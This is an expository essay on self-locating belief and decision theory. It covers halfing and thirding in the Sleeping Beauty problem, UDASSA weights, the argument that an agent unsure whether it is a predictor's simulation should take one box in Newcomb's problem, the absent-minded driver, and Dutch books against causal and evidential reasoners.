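Indifference doesn't determine how to compare worlds that contain different numbers of runs. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

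Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the predictor tosses a coin and guesses after heads but runs S after tails. S then runs once after heads and twice after tails.

David Lewis answers 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she already knew that she would wake up at least once, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking up.

Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. When she wakes, she can't tell which of three situations she is in: Monday after heads, Monday after tails or Tuesday after tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should consider Monday and Tuesday equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers wake her on Monday whichever way the coin lands and could put off the toss until that night. So she should give all three situations equal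 credence. Over many repetitions, a third of her awakenings follow heads, though a halfer can reply that the coin lands heads in half of the experiments.

Lewis's answer has an awkward consequence. If Beauty starts with credence 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each of the two tails situations (Monday and Tuesday), learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads to 2/3, even though she knows that the coin is fair and it may not have been tossed yet. Lewis accepted this. "Double halfers" avoid it by keeping her credence in heads at 1/2 even after she learns the day, but they have to give up the usual method of updating, which is to rule out Tuesday and scale up the remaining credences.

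### One run or nine

Thirding generalizes to any number of runs. An agent's credence that it is at a location L should be the expected number of runs at L, divided by the expected number of runs overall:

credence in L = Σ P(w) · n_L(w) / Σ P(w) · n(w).

Here P(*w*) is the prior probability of world *w*, n(*w*) is the number of runs in it that the agent can't tell apart from itself, and n_L(*w*) is the number of those runs at L. Halfing instead keeps each world's prior probability and divides it equally among the runs in that world.

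Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a single run and one with nine. The expected number of runs is 5, of which 4.5 are in the second world. Thirding therefore gives the second world a probability of 9/10, while halfing gives it 1/2. Each of the ten possible runs gets 1/10 under thirding. Under halfing, the lone run gets 1/2 and each of the nine gets 1/18.

If the runs in each world are numbered from 1, and one of them learns that it is number 1, a thirder and a double halfer both consider the two worlds equally likely. A Lewisian halfer becomes 90 per cent confident that there is only one run, even if a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet will decide whether the other eight happen.

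Bostrom (2002) proposes a further rule in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*. He points out that in a large enough universe, somebody makes every possible observation, so the fact that *somebody* observed something doesn't favour one theory over another. The evidence has to be that *we* observed it. His rule for using this evidence, the self-sampling assumption, is that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their "reference class".

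If the reference class contains only the runs, this gives the same answer as halfing. But suppose the class also includes 90 other people in each world. A random member of the class then has a 1/91 chance of being a run in the first world and a 9/99 chance in the second, so a run should assign the second world a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89. The answer gets closer to thirding's 0.9 as the class grows. Bostrom leaves open how to define the class, though the answer depends on it.

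Small differences between runs can have a similar effect. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell write in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (2022) that there is nothing like a consensus about how to update on self-locating evidence. One of the three leading rules they discuss, compartmentalized conditionalization, starts from how likely each world was to contain *anyone* with exactly the agent's evidence. If one world contains nine identical runs and the other contains one, the rule gives each world a probability of 1/2. But if each run sees a random number between 1 and 1,000, the nine-run world is almost nine times as likely to contain a run that sees, say, 413. Under this rule, a run that sees 413 should therefore give that world a probability of about 0.8996.

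In a more extreme example, Isaacs and his co-authors start with a one-in-a-million credence that there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes rather than one. Learning only that *someone* reads a particular 410-page book of gibberish then makes you almost certain that there are many universes. This kind of halfing therefore differs noticeably from thirding only when the runs match in almost every trivial detail, which is easier to arrange for programs than for people.

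Thirding has its own well-known problem, the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers like us. Before they run an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because we are almost certainly in the universe with more observers.

A recent defence of thirding tries to avoid this. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, propose a principle of self-locating indifference for cosmology. Imagine a long list of possible universes, in which each appears as often as a given theory says it should. An observer should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers on the list who share her present state of mind. For example, suppose that a universe with probability 1/3 contains one such observer, who will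 have a heart attack within a day. The alternative, with probability 2/3, contains two, one of whom will have a heart attack. The observer should put her own risk at 60 per cent. (Halfing would make it two in three.)

This is the thirding formula, but Azhar and his co-authors apply it only to the universes that a single theory allows. They don't give a theory extra credence for implying more observers. In the nine-run example, they would give the second world a credence of 9/10 if a coin toss decided between the two worlds, but apparently only 1/2 if the worlds came from two rival theories. This avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem, but it makes credence depend strangely on what counts as one theory. If we learned that a coin toss at the beginning of time had chosen between the rival laws, we would have to raise our credence in the second world from 1/2 to 9/10.

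Betting doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose each run can buy a ticket that pays $1 in the nine-run world. If every run buys its own ticket, the runs together break even at a price of 90 cents. If the nine runs share a single ticket, the break-even price is 50 cents. The runs can bet sensibly in both cases if they know how many tickets they are buying. Thirding does fit especially well with causal decision theory (CDT), and some theorems make this precise, but that is an argument about choice.

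### How many runs is a thick computer?

All these rules require us to count runs, and it isn't always clear how. Bostrom argued in 2006 that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, he reasoned, torturing someone would add no suffering to a universe large enough to already contain every possible experience.

He also argued that the number of experiences need not be a whole number, for example when a computer duplicates only part of its work. A puzzle about thick computers shows why someone might think this. Suppose a flat computer, two atoms thick, is running S, and someone slices it into two computers, each one atom thick and running S. There now seem to be two runs, but the atoms are doing the same thing as before. Either there was only one run before the cut, and putting a sheet of insulation between two layers of atoms created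 another, or there were already two, and a computer with wires nine times as thick contains nine times as many runs.

Kosoy concluded from similar cases that there is no fact about the number of copies. If that is right, thirding has no definite answer when the second world contains one computer with wires nine times as thick instead of nine separate computers. Thirding gives that world a probability of 1/2 if we count machines and 9/10 if we count layers.

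### Weighting runs by their descriptions

UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption", replaces the count with a weight for each observer-moment, meaning an observer at one moment with everything it is then experiencing. The weight comes from all the computer programs that output a description of that observer-moment. Each extra bit in a program halves its contribution, so the shortest programs contribute most. The idea is Dai's, and the later post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* reached it independently.

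Describing the contents of a brain directly would take an enormous number of bits. According to the post, describing a universe with simple laws and then saying where the brain is in it takes fewer. The program therefore has two parts, a description of the universe and a pointer to the brain.

In the nine-run example, suppose that the two universes take equally many bits to describe. The answer then depends on the pointers:

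- If the pointer is a description, "the run of S" is enough in the first world, but in the second we also have to say *which* run. This takes about 3.2 extra bits (log₂ 9), so each of the nine gets a ninth of the lone run's weight. The worlds have equal weight, as in halfing.
- If the pointer is a set of coordinates, it takes as many bits to pick out one of the nine as to pick out the lone run. All ten possible runs get equal weight, and the second world gets 9/10, as in thirding.

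The two kinds of pointer can also compete. Suppose it takes *d* bits to describe what a run of S is and *k* bits to give coordinates. If we add up both contributions, the second world's share is

(2⁻ᵈ + 9 · 2⁻ᵏ) / (2 · 2⁻ᵈ + 10 · 2⁻ᵏ).

This is close to 1/2 if *d* is much smaller than *k*, close to 9/10 if *d* is much larger, and 5/6 if they are equal. So UDASSA resembles halfing in a nearly empty universe, where a short description picks out the runs, and thirding in a crowded one, where coordinates are shorter.

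This helps to explain a dispute in the comments on *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that likewise favours hypotheses with short programs. The post argues that it leads to halfing, because if Omega tosses a coin and copies you on tails, you need an extra bit to specify which copy you are. One commenter replies that if coordinates are the shortest way to point to you, you should assign probability 2/3 to having been copied. Another says that Solomonoff induction is a form of thirding.

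The post also tries to show that its halfer would accept a losing series of trades. Omega shoots one of the two copies, and the survivor supposedly no longer needs the extra bit, so her credence that she was copied returns from 1/3 to 1/2. Omega can exploit this with offers of chocolate that leave both copies worse off and an uncopied person no better off. A commenter replies, correctly I think, that the dead copy is still part of the universe's history, so the extra bit remains, and the survivor should stay at 1/3 and refuse the last trade.

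UDASSA handles the thick computer better, because cutting it in two leaves the total weight unchanged. Before the cut, two equally short pointers lead to the run, one through each layer of atoms. After the cut, each run has one of them. But this gives a run on a thick computer twice the weight of a run on a thin one. Dai asks us to imagine that we live on the thick computer and must choose between moving to a thin one and a coin toss that may shut us down. Both options halve our expected weight, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. A pointer that finds the computer at an early stage and then tracks it through time might avoid this result, since losing a layer wouldn't make the computer much harder to track.

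UDASSA has other gaps. Its weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, and a language that describes the nine-run world in ten fewer bits multiplies that world's weight by 1,024. UDASSA also gives weights to moments without specifying which moments belong to the same life. If someone copies you and then copies the copy, UDASSA doesn't determine whether you should have expected to end up as the original with probability 1/2, because the first copying was an even split, or 1/3, because there are now three of you.

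### Existing more or mattering more

Dai has gone back and forth on whether these weights measure how much each observer-moment exists or how much we care about it.

If weights measure existence, we can be wrong about them, and they can explain, for example, why we aren't freak observers with disordered experiences. Those experiences would barely exist because they take so many bits to describe. But we would also have to accept that someone run on a computer twice as thick exists twice as much.

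If the weights measure how much we care about each run, we can ignore the thickness of the computer, because nothing obliges us to care more about a run whose description is simpler. But then we can't use the weights to explain why we aren't freak observers.

When a thirder and a halfer disagree about the nine-run example, at most one of them is right if they are talking about existence. If they are talking about care, the thirder cares equally about every run, the halfer cares equally about every world, and neither is mistaken.

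Adlam argues that in pure cases, where all the candidates are in one world, credences have no practical role except to measure how much you care about each candidate. Suppose somebody makes five copies of you, numbers them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feeds each in proportion to its number while it sleeps for a year. On waking, each copy has to bet on its own number before it can tell how heavy it is. If you want to maximize the copies' total winnings, they should all bet on 1. If you care about them in proportion to their mass, they may do better to bet on 10. No experiment could show which credences are correct, because they follow from whose winnings you want to maximize.

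Adlam doesn't think that pure reason requires equal credences either. The probability that a needle dropped on a wooden floor crosses a crack depends on whether we treat all angles as equally likely or all height differences between its ends. The way we drop the needle determines which is right. No such process puts you in one copy rather than another, so nothing determines whether each mind or, for instance, each kilogram should get equal credence. In mixed cases, she thinks reason may fix the credence of each world but never how to divide it within a world. The nine-run world would then keep its 1/2, and any division of that among its runs would be permissible.

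Azhar and his co-authors reply to a similar objection with an example of five clones in numbered rooms. Each clone has a creation number, which is its room number, and a second number that the experimenters assign at random. Everyone would give each possible random number a probability of 1/5, and Azhar and his co-authors see no relevant difference between the two kinds of number. If the experimenters clone every clone again for each of 100 rounds, and a wrong guess loses $1 while a right one wins $10, 99.77 per cent of the final clones make money by betting on either kind of number. Clones given the two lists of results without labels couldn't tell which list was which.

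Whatever credences a clone gives to the five rooms, its credence in each random number is 1/5, because the experimenters' randomization makes the numbers equally likely in every room. But nothing similar fixes its credence in each room. The unlabelled lists show that favouring room 3 would be arbitrary, but not that it would be inconsistent.

The better argument for indifference is that without it, we could protect almost any theory of a very large universe from almost any evidence, because we would be free to assume that we are among the rare observers who get misleading results. Adlam accepts that her view may undermine some reasoning about multiverses and simulations. But in a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, the problem would extend to ordinary laboratory measurements.

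Azhar and his co-authors also show that their principle maximizes the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions. That is a sensible aim for science, but it gives every observer equal weight, which is the kind of choice that Adlam says rationality does not settle.

An agent in Newcomb's problem may have less reason to count every run equally. The run inside the predictor ends once the forecast is made and never spends any money. If Adlam is right, the agent can rationally give zero credence to being that run, and a causal reasoner that does so will take both boxes.

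## Should an agent that may be the predictor's model take only one box?

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem because the choice comes too late to affect the forecast. But if the predictor makes its forecast by running the agent's program, that run chooses first, and its choice determines whether the predictor fills the opaque box. An agent that might be that run therefore has an ordinary causal reason to take one box.

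### Where the argument came from

Several people thought of this independently. Neal mentions in a footnote to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that he wrote a paper about it twenty years earlier, which the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected. Aaronson recalls in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that he had the idea around 2002. He published it in November 2005, in the blog post that defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour. A blogger called Count Iblis posted the same idea a month later.

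Aaronson wanted to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. He argues that someone who can decide on a whim is hard to predict. In his example, the predictor reminds you of a summer camp counsellor who told you off for hiding candy bars. You count the letters in the camp's name, the counsellor's name and "candy bar", and take one box because the total is odd. To foresee this, a predictor must have your memories and follow your train of thought. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", by analogy with a term from computer science, because anyone who can reliably predict this choice should be able to predict anything else about you. He concludes that the predictor must be running a copy of you, and that you can't tell whether you are the copy, even by pinching yourself, since the copy does the same.

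Neal reaches the same conclusion from a general warning about thought experiments. He argues that people accept a fantastic assumption and then reason as if everything else were still normal. Here the fantastic assumption is a predictor who is almost never wrong about people. The only plausible way Neal can see to predict people this well is to measure a person's brain in great detail and simulate it. If consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation is a second conscious being, and you can't know that you aren't it. Neal would otherwise find the case for taking both boxes convincing.

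Neal also uses the argument to answer Nozick, who had supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend sees, he would want you to take both. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, if the predictor is simulating you but not him, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation will recommend one box. The second point holds only if the friend might be simulated too. A friend who knew he was real would know that you were real, and would still recommend both boxes.

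### How likely is likely enough?

Let *c* be the agent's credence that it is the model, and suppose for now that it wants the real agent to end up with as much money as possible. If it is the model, taking one box adds $1,000,000 to what the real agent will get. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

1,000,000 · c − 1,000 · (1 − c) = 1,001,000 · c − 1,000 dollars.

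At a credence of 1/2, the expected gain from taking one box is $499,500, as Cooper and colleagues calculate. The two options are worth the same when *c* is 1/1,001, or slightly less than 0.1 per cent. An agent that is 99.9 per cent sure that it is the real agent should therefore take one box, though its expected gain is only a dollar. If Adlam is right that agents may divide their credence among their runs as they like, a causal reasoner can still justify taking both boxes, but only if its credence that it is the model is below 1/1,001.

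In *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a mathematics student works through the same case without assuming that the two runs choose alike. The student gives even odds to each choice the other run might make. Two-boxing is then worth $250,750 and one-boxing $750,250. The gap of $499,500 is the same whatever the odds, because the other run's choice changes the value of both options by the same amount. So it doesn't matter that even odds look strange for an exact model, which does whatever the agent does.

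The argument also works for less accurate predictors. Cooper and colleagues describe one that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin and, after heads, decides at random whether to fill the box. After tails, it runs the agent and fills the box if the agent takes one box. As in the Sleeping Beauty problem, the agent's credence depends on whether it is a halfer or a thirder:

| Rule | Credence in being the model | Advantage of one-boxing |
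| --- | --- | --- |
| Halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | about $332,667 |

The agent should take one box under both halfing and thirding. The choice of rule would matter if the prize were much smaller. If the opaque box could hold only $2,500, one-boxing would lose $125 under halfing and gain about $167 under thirding.

A predictor can also be right 75 per cent of the time while always running a perfect simulation, since, as Neal points out, a careless assistant could make the mistakes. If the assistant gets the box wrong a quarter of the time, the model's choice shifts the chance of a full box by 50 percentage points instead of 100, and an agent with 50 per cent credence that it is the model gains $249,500 on average by one-boxing. Neal adds that another kind of mistake would undermine the problem. If the simulation goes wrong whenever a player thinks of a particular argument,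 a player who has just thought of it has no reason to trust the forecast.

The student applies the same reasoning to a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent receives $1,000,000 if the coin lands one way, provided it would pay $100 if the coin landed the other way. The predictor simulates the agent only if the coin lands on the reward side. Each possible world then contains exactly one run in which the agent is asked for money, so halfers and thirders agree that the agent should give even odds to being the simulated one. Paying therefore has an expected value $499,950 higher than refusing. This agent pays because, for all it knows, the coin has landed in its favour and the request is part of the simulation, whereas Dai's agent pays even if it knows that the coin has gone against it.

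### One model for many players

If *n* identical agents are about to play in identical rooms, a predictor can run their program once and fill all their boxes accordingly. All *n* + 1 runs are in the same world, so under both halfing and thirding each run should have a credence of 1/(*n* + 1) in being the model. With a million players, that credence is far below 1/1,001, so it might seem that they should all take both boxes.

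But the break-even credence of 1/1,001 assumes that the model's choice fills only one box, and here it fills *n*. For an agent that wants the players' total winnings to be as large as possible, the advantage of one-boxing is

n · 1,000,000 / (n + 1) − n · 1,000 / (n + 1) = 999,000 · n / (n + 1) dollars.

This is $499,500 with one player, about $908,182 with ten and just under $999,000 with a million. As the number of players grows, each run is less likely to be the model, but the model's choice matters more, and one-boxing remains the better choice for every *n*.

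The result depends on whose money each agent cares about. Suppose each real player wants money only for herself, and the model cares about only one player. The model's choice then matters for one box instead of *n*, and the advantage of taking one box becomes (1,000,000 − 1,000*n*)/(*n* + 1) dollars. This is negative once there are more than 1,000 players.

### Whose money does the model want?

Even with a single player, the argument fails unless the simulated person wants the real one to have the money, since the simulated person will never spend any of it. Neal explicitly requires the simulated person either to have some sympathy for the real one or to have already meant to give the winnings to charity. The charity case needs no sympathy, because both want the same charity to get the money.

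Aaronson didn't mention the condition in his post, but it came up in the comments. A reader suggested that someone who might be in a simulation should doubt that the contents of the boxes are fixed, because the simulator could decide what to put in them after seeing the choice. Aaronson answered that, by assumption, even a simulated player aims to maximize what the real one earns. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, he describes the two as separate entities that are "tethered together" and share common interests. He thinks we have to picture them this way to treat the problem as one about free choice at all. This is a way to picture the model, but it doesn't give the model a reason to care about the real agent.

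The student is more open about the difficulty, and admits to being unsure whether the assumption is reasonable and seeing it as a possible point of failure. The student argues that anyone designing such an agent would want to build it this way. A version of the argument on Constructor Theory, the website of a research programme in physics, replaces the money with puppies. Its simulated chooser opens one box to get the real one as many puppies as possible, which again assumes that the two share an interest. The formal treatments make the same assumption. Cooper and colleagues assign a single utility to each way the game can end, whichever run the agent turns out to be. Taylor (2016) does the same in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, where the predictor's simulation is another point at which the same agent acts.

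After Aaronson repeated his argument in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated player finds on opening the box, and another asked why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation as soon as it had its answer. If the predictor does that, a purely selfish agent gets nothing from either choice if it is the model and loses $1,000 by one-boxing if it isn't, so it should take both boxes unless it is certain that it is the model. If the simulation continues long enough for the model to enjoy its winnings, the predictor decides what they are, and the selfish model should still take both boxes unless the predictor rewards it for taking one.

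The predictor foresees this, and the real agent gets $1,000. Before the predictor examined it, the selfish agent had a good causal reason to make itself care about its copies, because any later copy would have shared that concern and filled the box. So the student is right about design, but that gives a selfish model no reason to take one box once the simulation is running.

With the usual prizes, one-boxing can be better even if the model cares very little about the real agent. Suppose the model values a dollar in the real agent's pocket as much as *k* dollars in its own. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the model or the real agent, one-boxing is better whenever *k* is more than 0.001.

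A selfish model might also count the real agent's money as its own. One puzzle in Aaronson's essay is a trip to Mars in which a machine scans you, a second machine builds a duplicate of you there, and someone destroys the original. Anyone who would happily travel that way already treats a duplicate's future as their own. The real agent in Newcomb's problem will have all the model's memories, up to and including the choice, so it isn't obvious that such a traveller could regard the real agent as someone else.

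### Predictors that run nothing

A predictor that tests the agent's genes or looks up statistics doesn't run the agent at all. An agent that knows this has no chance of being a simulation, so under CDT it should take both boxes. (Cooper and colleagues' suggestion that an agent might identify with anything that behaves as it does would avoid this, but it drops the idea that there is a run for the agent to be.)

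Aaronson's defence is that only a copy of you could predict you reliably. One commenter, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor only has to forecast your choice of box, which may involve only a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could base the choice on any memory or feeling you liked. The student argues similarly that if the predictor couldn't follow some process in your head, you could use that process to thwart it. These arguments show that some people would be hard to predict, but not that everyone would be. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years, for example, would be easy to predict without a brain scan.

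Wolfgang also had a more ingenious objection. Suppose Aaronson's argument becomes so famous that the predictor only has to check whether a player knows and accepts it. The forecasts could be as accurate as before, but nobody would be in a simulation, so people who accept the argument should now take both boxes. Aaronson joked in reply that a predictor can't rest on its laurels. He conceded quite a lot by saying this, because it means the argument can stop applying to people once they are known to be convinced by it.

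Neal thinks that anyone who wants the paradox taken seriously should at least hint at how the predictor could be so accurate without simulating people or receiving information from the future. This demand is fair if the predictor is almost never wrong about anybody, but less fair if it is right 60 per cent of the time, which is already enough for causal and evidential reasoners to disagree.

An agent usually won't know how the predictor works, and this uncertainty helps the argument for one-boxing. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *m* that the predictor runs the agent's program once, and that otherwise it runs nothing. This case has the same structure as the one in which the predictor tosses a coin. Under halfing, the agent's credence in being the model is *m*/2, and one-boxing is better when *m* is above about 0.2 per cent. Under thirding, the credence is *m*/(1 + *m*), and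 the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. An agent that thinks the chance of a simulation is only 1 in 400 should therefore take one box.

Even this may be too high for human players. Neal notes that simulating a person may be impossible in principle if the brain depends on quantum effects, because nobody can copy a quantum state without disturbing the original. Aaronson's essay explores whether physics might prevent perfect copies of minds, but he warns that the puzzles such copies would create are not evidence that copying is impossible. These doubts don't apply to a program on an ordinary computer, which anyone can copy exactly.

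### If the agent could tell

The argument also works only if the agent is unsure which run it is. If it can tell, as in the case where its shoes are blue only in the simulation, the real agent will take both boxes. If the model cares about the real agent, it will still take only one, and the real agent will leave with $1,001,000.

An agent that cares about its real counterpart benefits from being able to tell whether it is the predictor's model. The predictor's forecasts about such agents come out wrong, so a long record of success is some evidence that players can't tell, though weak evidence if few of them tried.

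An agent that starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in the real room or the simulation needs evidence more than 1,000 times as likely in the real room as in the simulation before two-boxing becomes the better choice. A draught or the smell of the carpet would be strong enough evidence only if the agent were very confident that the predictor couldn't simulate it.

One reader of Aaronson's post proposed to assume that he was the simulation and take only the first box, so that the real him could take both. Aaronson answered that the real him would take only one box too, because the two are "the same" person. A causal reasoner can give a similar answer without any claim about identity. The real player has the same evidence as the simulation, so he will also assume that he is the simulation and leave the $1,000 behind.

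### Affecting the act or the forecast

Functional decision theory (FDT) and related theories also recommend taking one box, but they hold that the agent's output determines both the act and the forecast, which makes one-boxing better by $999,000. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent relying on the simulation argument can influence either its real act or the forecast, but never both. For that agent, one-boxing is better by $499,500, the average of a $1,000,000 gain if it is in the predictor's model and a $1,000 loss if it is making the real choice.

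Some readers of the student's essay suspected that it tacitly assumed backward causation. One insisted that the real choice is entangled with an earlier observation, and that CDT can't accept this. The student replied by listing the events in order: the predictor scans agent A and runs a copy, agent B; B chooses; the predictor commits to its forecast; and then A chooses. Only B's choice affects the forecast. Neal added in the same discussion that we can treat A and B as two different people making two decisions. He compared not knowing which of them you are to knowing that you are descended from someone famous, but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. He argued that this kind of uncertainty doesn't undermine CDT.

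The simulation argument's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to work out what would follow if a mathematical fact were false. FDT does require this, and its defenders can't yet explain how to do it. But the simulation argument's advice depends on how the predictor works, what the simulated agent values and how sure the agent is that it is real. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, a causal reasoner with no other motive pays the driver only if it suspects that it is in the driver's model rather than the real city.

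Aaronson's original post is somewhere between the two approaches. He wrote that you "lead a double life" inside the predictor's head, which suggests a single agent who settles both the act and the forecast at once. In the later essay, he asks how you know that you aren't "actually" the simulation, which is Neal's version. A causal reasoner can use only Neal's version, because it has to treat the other run's choice as fixed when making its own.

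## Can beliefs about location always make causal reasoning choose the best policy?

The simulation argument gives a causal reasoner a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem by changing its beliefs about where it is, without changing its decision theory. The result would be more impressive if, whenever something predicts or resembles an agent, some reasonable beliefs about location led causal decision theory (CDT) to the ex ante optimal policy. Several theorems address whether this is possible, and the oldest comes from two economists who studied a problem about a forgetful driver.

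### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to take the second exit off the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he misses both exits he sleeps at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. His situation is like that of a program that may run twice on the same input.

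Let *p* be the probability that he drives on when he reaches an exit. He gets home if he drives on once and then turns off, and he ends up at the motel if he drives on twice, so his plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Always turning off is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. The best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Once he is on the road, he seems to have a reason to change his mind. Under this plan he is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first. If he now calculates the best value of *p* from here on, he gets 1/3. Yet he has learned nothing since he left the bar, where he already knew he would reach an exit, and he still wants the same things.

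Piccione and Rubinstein suggest resolving the problem by having the driver reconsider only what he does now, assuming that he follows the original plan at the other exit. Turning off is then worth 2/5 × 4, or 8/5. Driving on is worth 2 if he is at the first exit, since he then has a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of the motel, and 1 if he is at the second, so its expected value is also 8/5. Since neither act is better, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

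Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) describe this as letting people reassess their immediate action but not their plan of future actions. It suits a causal reasoner, because turning the wheel now doesn't cause him to turn it at the other exit. A policy is *ratifiable* if, when the agent expects to follow it, no act looks better than the ones it recommends. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that with thirding credences, an ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable. Taylor's 2016 theorem extends the result to problems in which a predictor simulates the agent.

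### Following the slope

The driver's case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose he raises *p* by a tiny amount ε at both exits. At the first exit, driving on is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* more than turning off, which is 4 − 3*p*. At the second it is worth 3 less, but he only gets there with probability *p*. The value of the whole plan therefore changes by

ε · [(4 − 3p) − 3p] = ε · (4 − 6p).

The causal reasoner on the road adds up the same two terms, but weights them by his credences, 1/(1 + *p*) for the first exit and *p*/(1 + *p*) for the second. For him, the advantage of driving on is

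(4 − 6p) / (1 + p).

This is the slope of the plan's ex ante value divided by the number of exits he expects to reach. If a slightly higher chance of driving on would improve the plan, driving on also looks better to him on the road. At *p* = 2/3 the slope is zero, so he is indifferent.

Halfing doesn't have this property. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a halfing rule, which they find reasonable. Under the best plan, it gives the driver a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first exit. Driving on is then worth 5/3 and turning off 4/3, so he abandons the plan. They add that a causal reasoner who uses this rule is open to a kind of money pump. For example, a coin toss decides whether he acts once or twice, and each time he acts, he is offered a deal that gains him $1.10 if he acts only once and loses him $1 otherwise. He accepts every time, which leaves him with an even chance of gaining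 $1.10 or losing $2.

The theorem works in only one direction. A plan can be ratifiable without being optimal, because a slope measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose the first exit is worth 1 to the driver, the second 0 and the motel 2. He should always drive on. But if he expects himself always to turn off, he concludes that he is at the first exit and that driving on would only take him to the second, where he would turn off and get 0. So he turns off and gets 1. Driving on with probability 1/4 is also ratifiable, though it is the worst plan available, worth 7/8. Battigalli (1997) found that every optimal plan passes a related consistency test, but so do some inefficient ones.

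Piccione and Rubinstein mention that such problems can also be read with the decision maker as an organization whose members share the same interests but can't communicate. Each member may be doing the best thing given what the others do, even if they would all gain by changing together. The same can happen with a causal reasoner's runs. Better beliefs about location won't fix this, since in this example the driver's beliefs about which exit he is at are already correct.

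### Evidential reasoners can lose too

An evidential reasoner already treats its choice as evidence about what its other runs do, so evidential decision theory (EDT) might seem not to need any of this. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, EDT even makes up for halfing. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers, which is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 if it landed heads. A causal halfer considers all of these bets fair, but she loses 5 however the coin lands.

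An evidential halfer turns down the second bet. If the coin landed heads, accepting gains her 10, but if it landed tails, she expects to accept on both days and lose 20. Rachael Briggs generalized this in 2010 by proving that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books. The two accept the same bets because the thirder factors the number of awakenings into her credences, while the evidential halfer factors it into her payoffs. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends halfing, therefore rejects CDT as unsuitable for the problem.

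Briggs's proof tacitly assumes that Beauty sees the same thing each time she wakes. Conitzer (2015) dropped this assumption in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. His Beauty wakes on both days, in rooms of different colours, and forgets Monday by Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

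A bookmaker offers her two kinds of bet. The first, on Sunday, costs 20 and returns 42 if there is a grey room. The second costs 24 and returns 33 if there isn't one, and he offers it whenever she wakes in a white or black room. These are her results if she accepts everything:

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
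| Bets on waking | −24 | +9 and +9 | +9 and +9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Everybody should take the Sunday bet. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, she can rule out "black, then grey". Halfers and thirders agree that the other three sequences are equally likely, so the chance that there is no grey room is 2/3. If she reasons causally, she values the second bet at 22, which is less than it costs, so she refuses it.

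An evidential reasoner notices that black and white play the same part in the problem, so if she accepts in a white room, she presumably accepts in a black one too. With probability 2/3 she gains 18 over the two days, and with probability 1/3 she loses 24. Her average gain is 4, so she accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept in black rooms, and she is certain to lose 2 overall, even if the bookmaker tells her his whole strategy in advance.

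Her calculation includes the black rooms in which the bet wins but leaves out the one in which it loses, because that room occurs only in the sequence she has ruled out. Before the experiment, she could have seen that always accepting the second bet loses 3 on average. She could avoid this loss by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choices in black ones. Conitzer thinks this would be like seeing Kim treat the person on her left kindly and drawing no conclusion about how she treats people on her right.

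The trap also works without memory loss, since Conitzer builds a version for two like-minded Beauties who share a bank account. He doubts that the trap extends to cases where an act is evidence about something other than a similar choice, such as a predictor's decision. But the example shows that EDT doesn't always choose the ex ante optimal policy either.

### Dorothea and Theodora

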